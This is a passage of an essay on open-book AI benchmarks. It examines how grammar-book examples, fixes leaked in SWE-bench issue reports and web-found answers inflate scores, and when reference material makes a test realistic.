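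Linguists have only recently documented the Kalamang language, so language models had seen almost none of it in training. In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues built *Machine Translation from One Book*, a benchmark in which a model translates between Kalamang and English with a 500-page grammar in its context window. Good translations would suggest that the model had learned a language by reading about it, much as a good With Clues score would suggest that a model had reasoned over a booklet.

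But the grammar also contains more than a thousand Kalamang sentences with English translations. A model could translate by matching words and phrases in these sentences, without using the linguist's explanations. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* by splitting the book into translated examples and explanatory text. The table gives their results for Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model whose context window can hold the whole book. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure how much the characters and words in a translation overlap with those in a reference translation.

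| What the model read | Approximate length in words | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reference material | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Only the book's examples | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Only the book's explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| A separate word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| A few of the book's sentences, chosen for each test sentence | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

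Aycock and colleagues conclude that almost all the improvement comes from the examples. The result for translation into English clearly supports this, since adding 81,300 words of explanation to the examples changed the score by −0.3 points. But in the other direction, the explanations added 3.6 points.

The explanations look much more useful when the model has nothing else. On their own, they raise scores by 11.6 points for translation into Kalamang and 14.8 for translation into English, or about half and two thirds, respectively, of what the whole book adds. The two halves of the book clearly overlap, so each adds less when the model already has the other. Anyone who split a hint booklet this way would have to test the halves separately as well as together.

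The overlap is probably vocabulary. The explanations quote many Kalamang words with their meanings, and Aycock and colleagues found that a prompt's score depended closely on how many of the test sentences' words it contained. This also explains why a bare word list did better than the explanations in both translation directions. The correlation leaves little for grammar to explain, although it covers a limited number of prompts and can't exclude a small benefit from grammar.

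The last row of the table is like giving an agent only the relevant hint. For each word in the test sentence, a program picked up to five similar sentences from the book. The model translated into Kalamang better with only these sentences, less than a hundredth of the text, than with the whole book. At least for this model, much of the difficulty was in finding the useful sentences in the book.

Grammar may matter less than vocabulary in translation, so Aycock and colleagues also tried a task that should favour the explanations. The model had to label each part of a Kalamang word with its meaning or grammatical function. It labelled 45.4% of the parts correctly with only the examples, 40.1% with the whole book and 21.0% with only the explanations. The best result, 46.1%, came from combining the examples with a compact list of the language's grammatical features, such as word order. The model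 could apparently use some grammatical information, but not when it was spread over 81,300 words of prose written for linguists.

These results come from a small 2024 model and a test set of 100 sentences. A current model may well benefit more from the explanations. Testing the original claim would still require the same control, because a higher score with the whole book could again come from the examples.

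### Fixes inside bug reports

SWE-bench collects 2,294 issues from 12 Python projects. An issue is a public bug report or feature request, often with a discussion below it. The agent gets the issue and the project's code and writes a patch, which succeeds if it passes a set of tests. The benchmark is meant to measure whether an agent can solve real software problems.

People who report bugs often suggest how to fix them. *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) examined 251 patches by SWE-agent, an agent that used GPT-4 and led the public ranking at the time, and compared each with the developers' patch, the issue report and the comments.

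| Finding | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The issue or its comments contained the solution | 82 | 32.7% |
| The patch was wrong, incomplete or in the wrong place, but passed weak tests | 78 | 31.1% |
| The patch was correct and the agent had not been given the solution | 91 | 36.3% |

In one issue from SymPy, a mathematics library, the report included the exact code change that was needed.

If only the last group counts, the agent's success rate falls from 12.47% to 3.97%. (A later passage gives 5.49% instead. The higher figure matches a count that keeps 35 more patches, for which Aleithan and colleagues had no log confirming that every test had passed.)

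The 3.97% is better read as a lower limit, because it counts all 82 tasks with a visible solution as failures, and the agent might have solved some of them without seeing it. If it had solved all of them, the rate would be 7.5%, so the true figure is between the two. The audit also started from successful patches, so it doesn't show how often the agent failed despite having the solution. If a third of the failed tasks had also contained a fix, the agent would have succeeded about as often with a fix as without one.

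Deleting the fix from each issue and running the agent again would show directly how much the leaked fixes help. Aleithan and colleagues instead built a new collection of issues posted after the models' training data ended, leaving out any that contained a solution. SWE-agent solved 0.55% of these. AutoCodeRover with GPT-4o solved 3.83%, compared with 18.83% on the original benchmark. Leaked fixes probably account for some of the decline, but contamination may too, and the new issues may have been harder.

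OpenAI had meanwhile released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that developers had checked by hand for vague descriptions and unfair tests. The check did not screen out issue reports that contained the solution, because a report that includes the fix is very clear. Of the 112 Verified tasks that SWE-agent solved, 37 (33%) had the solution in the report, almost exactly the share in the full benchmark.

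By August 2026, the criticisms were common knowledge among researchers. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) credits SWE-bench with establishing the standard form of the task, and cites two independent audits in which success rates fell by more than half after filtering. It describes a move to harder tests such as SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks are longer and involve several files. It also presents SWE-bench Verified as the answer to the audits' concerns, but this overstates how well SWE-bench Verified deals with leaked solutions. The corrected success rates are now mostly of historical interest, because today's agents are far better than GPT-4 was and would very probably solve many of the 82 tasks without being shown how.

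### Answers that the agent finds for itself

In all these cases, the evaluator chose the reference material and could have checked it, whereas an agent with web search chooses its own. Some benchmarks use difficult questions to measure how well such agents gather and combine information from many pages. If someone has posted the benchmark online, the agent may come across the answers.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of this problem:

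- *Benchmark metadata leakage* happens when the search results include addresses that reveal a benchmark's name or the number of a question. The agent has not opened the page yet, but its search has turned from the subject of the question to the benchmark itself.
- *Question-context leakage* gives the agent material about the question that narrows down the possible answers.
- *Explicit answer leakage* gives it the answer, and the agent only has to copy it.

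The three levels correspond quite closely to the printed question, the early tiers and the final tier of an InvisiClues entry. The classification applies to each step of a run, so a single run can pass through all three levels, just as a player can work down an entry.

Finding a leaked answer in the record of a run doesn't show how much it raised the score. Suppose an agent answers 300 of 500 questions correctly, or 60%. The record shows that it opened pages containing the answers to 40 of the questions, and it got 38 of those right. Counting all 40 as failures would leave 262 correct answers, or 52.4%. But when the experimenter blocks the pages and reruns the 40 questions, the agent gets 20 right. Its corrected score is 282, or 56.4%, so the leak added 3.6 points. Counting the questions as failures would have put the effect at 7.6 points, about twice its actual size. The same difficulty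 arises with the SWE-bench audit.

Experimenters can block only the pages they know about, and copies can appear at other addresses. A text adventure would be an especially poor test for an agent with web search, because the agent could find a walkthrough of the game without finding the benchmark.

### When a test should be open-book

Programmers read the whole discussion of a bug before they fix it, and scientists look up formulas. Ryan and colleagues write that reading NetHack's source code is "practically a rite of passage" for its keenest players. If an agent will have reference material on the job, a test without any would underestimate how useful the agent is and reward models for memorising things they could look up. An agent that finds a proposed fix in a bug report and applies it correctly has done what the project's maintainers would want.

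This argument holds only if the material in the test would also be available on the job. A rulebook, a grammar and a program's source code exist before anyone starts on the task, but a scientist wrote each SciCode note for a problem that already had a solution. The note on the row of particles contains the derivation, and a researcher with a new problem would have to do that step before anyone could write such a note. GPT-5.5's 90.6% with notes is therefore a reasonable guide to how well it would program for a physicist who has worked out the equations, while the 65.6% is a better guide if the physicist hasn't.

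An agent assigned a bug report on the first day would see any fix the reporter suggested, but not one that came up in the comments a month later. A test that includes those comments measures how well the agent performs at a later and easier stage of the work. A benchmark answer leaked on the web has no counterpart on the job, because nobody asks an agent to research a question that already has an answer key.

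Even a realistic open-book test supports claims only about work with similar material. Gemini 1.5 Flash's scores in Kalamang depended on which words the prompt contained, so we can't assume similar scores for a language whose grammar book has few translated examples, even if it explains the grammar well. Similarly, we can't assume that scores on coding tasks with bug reports would hold for projects whose users write worse reports.

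An open-book result is also weak evidence that an agent could have produced the material itself. This matters most for claims about discovery or learning, where the agent has to work without a book that covers the problem. GPT-6 Astra's victory shows that an agent can win NetHack with the source code and whatever it remembers about a famous game. The difference between two and ten playthroughs of *Earthborne Rangers* is much better evidence of whether an agent can master an unfamiliar game by playing it.
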